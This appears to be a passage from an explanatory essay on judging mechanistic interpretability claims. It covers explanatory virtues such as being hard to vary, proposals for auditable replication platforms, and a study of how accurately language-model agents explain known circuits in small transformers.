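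Philosophers of science have also proposed qualities of a good explanation that the eight requirements mostly ignore. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect these "explanatory virtues", which include simplicity, unifying separate observations and succeeding on new problems. One of them, being hard to vary, has a formula:

score = log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity

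An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. Suppose a rule for choosing verbs takes 20 bits to state and gives the observed choices a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, for a score of −10 − 20 = −30 bits. An exception for the word "scissors" adds 8 bits and raises the probability to 2⁻⁷. The score falls to −7 − 28 = −35 bits, so the exception isn't worth adding.

Preferring the simpler account is a sensible way to choose between accounts that pass the same tests, and it discourages patching an account after each failure. But simplicity can't replace the tests, because a network's actual mechanism may be messy, and pruning has produced circuits that are simple but wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as promising because they cover many of the explanatory virtues.

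Supporters of the pragmatic approach can fairly object that debugging one harmful answer requires less than assurance does. It still requires an intervention on the suspected cause and a comparison with other edits of the same size, but not the wide range of inputs or the second team.

### Who would check, and at what cost

Peer review hasn't been enough to settle which account is right. The main example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how small networks carry out the same mathematical operation. Wu and colleagues later showed that both were partly right, and that a more detailed explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

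Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms at any time. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Their draft guidelines include testing on random samples, running the method on null models and checking the recall of SAE features. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, so they want the guidelines to inform judgement rather than replace it. Medicine and biology have benefited from similar standards, but this proposal is untested.

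AI agents could greatly reduce the work all this takes. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 circuits from small transformers with known mechanisms. The agents observed each component, proposed a role for it and wrote code to test the proposal. The best agent at choosing roles from five options was right for 79% of the 163 components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best agent at identifying tasks was right for 83% of the circuits. In a test on a known addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components. Newer models have since replaced the four in the study, so current agents probably do better.

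The agents' first hypotheses were usually reasonable, and most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run or questions left unresolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code runs succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents can also propose many hypotheses with little effort, which makes the problem of repeated attempts worse. If they propose 1,000 false accounts and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. The final tests therefore need to use data the agents have never seen, with a threshold that accounts for every attempt.
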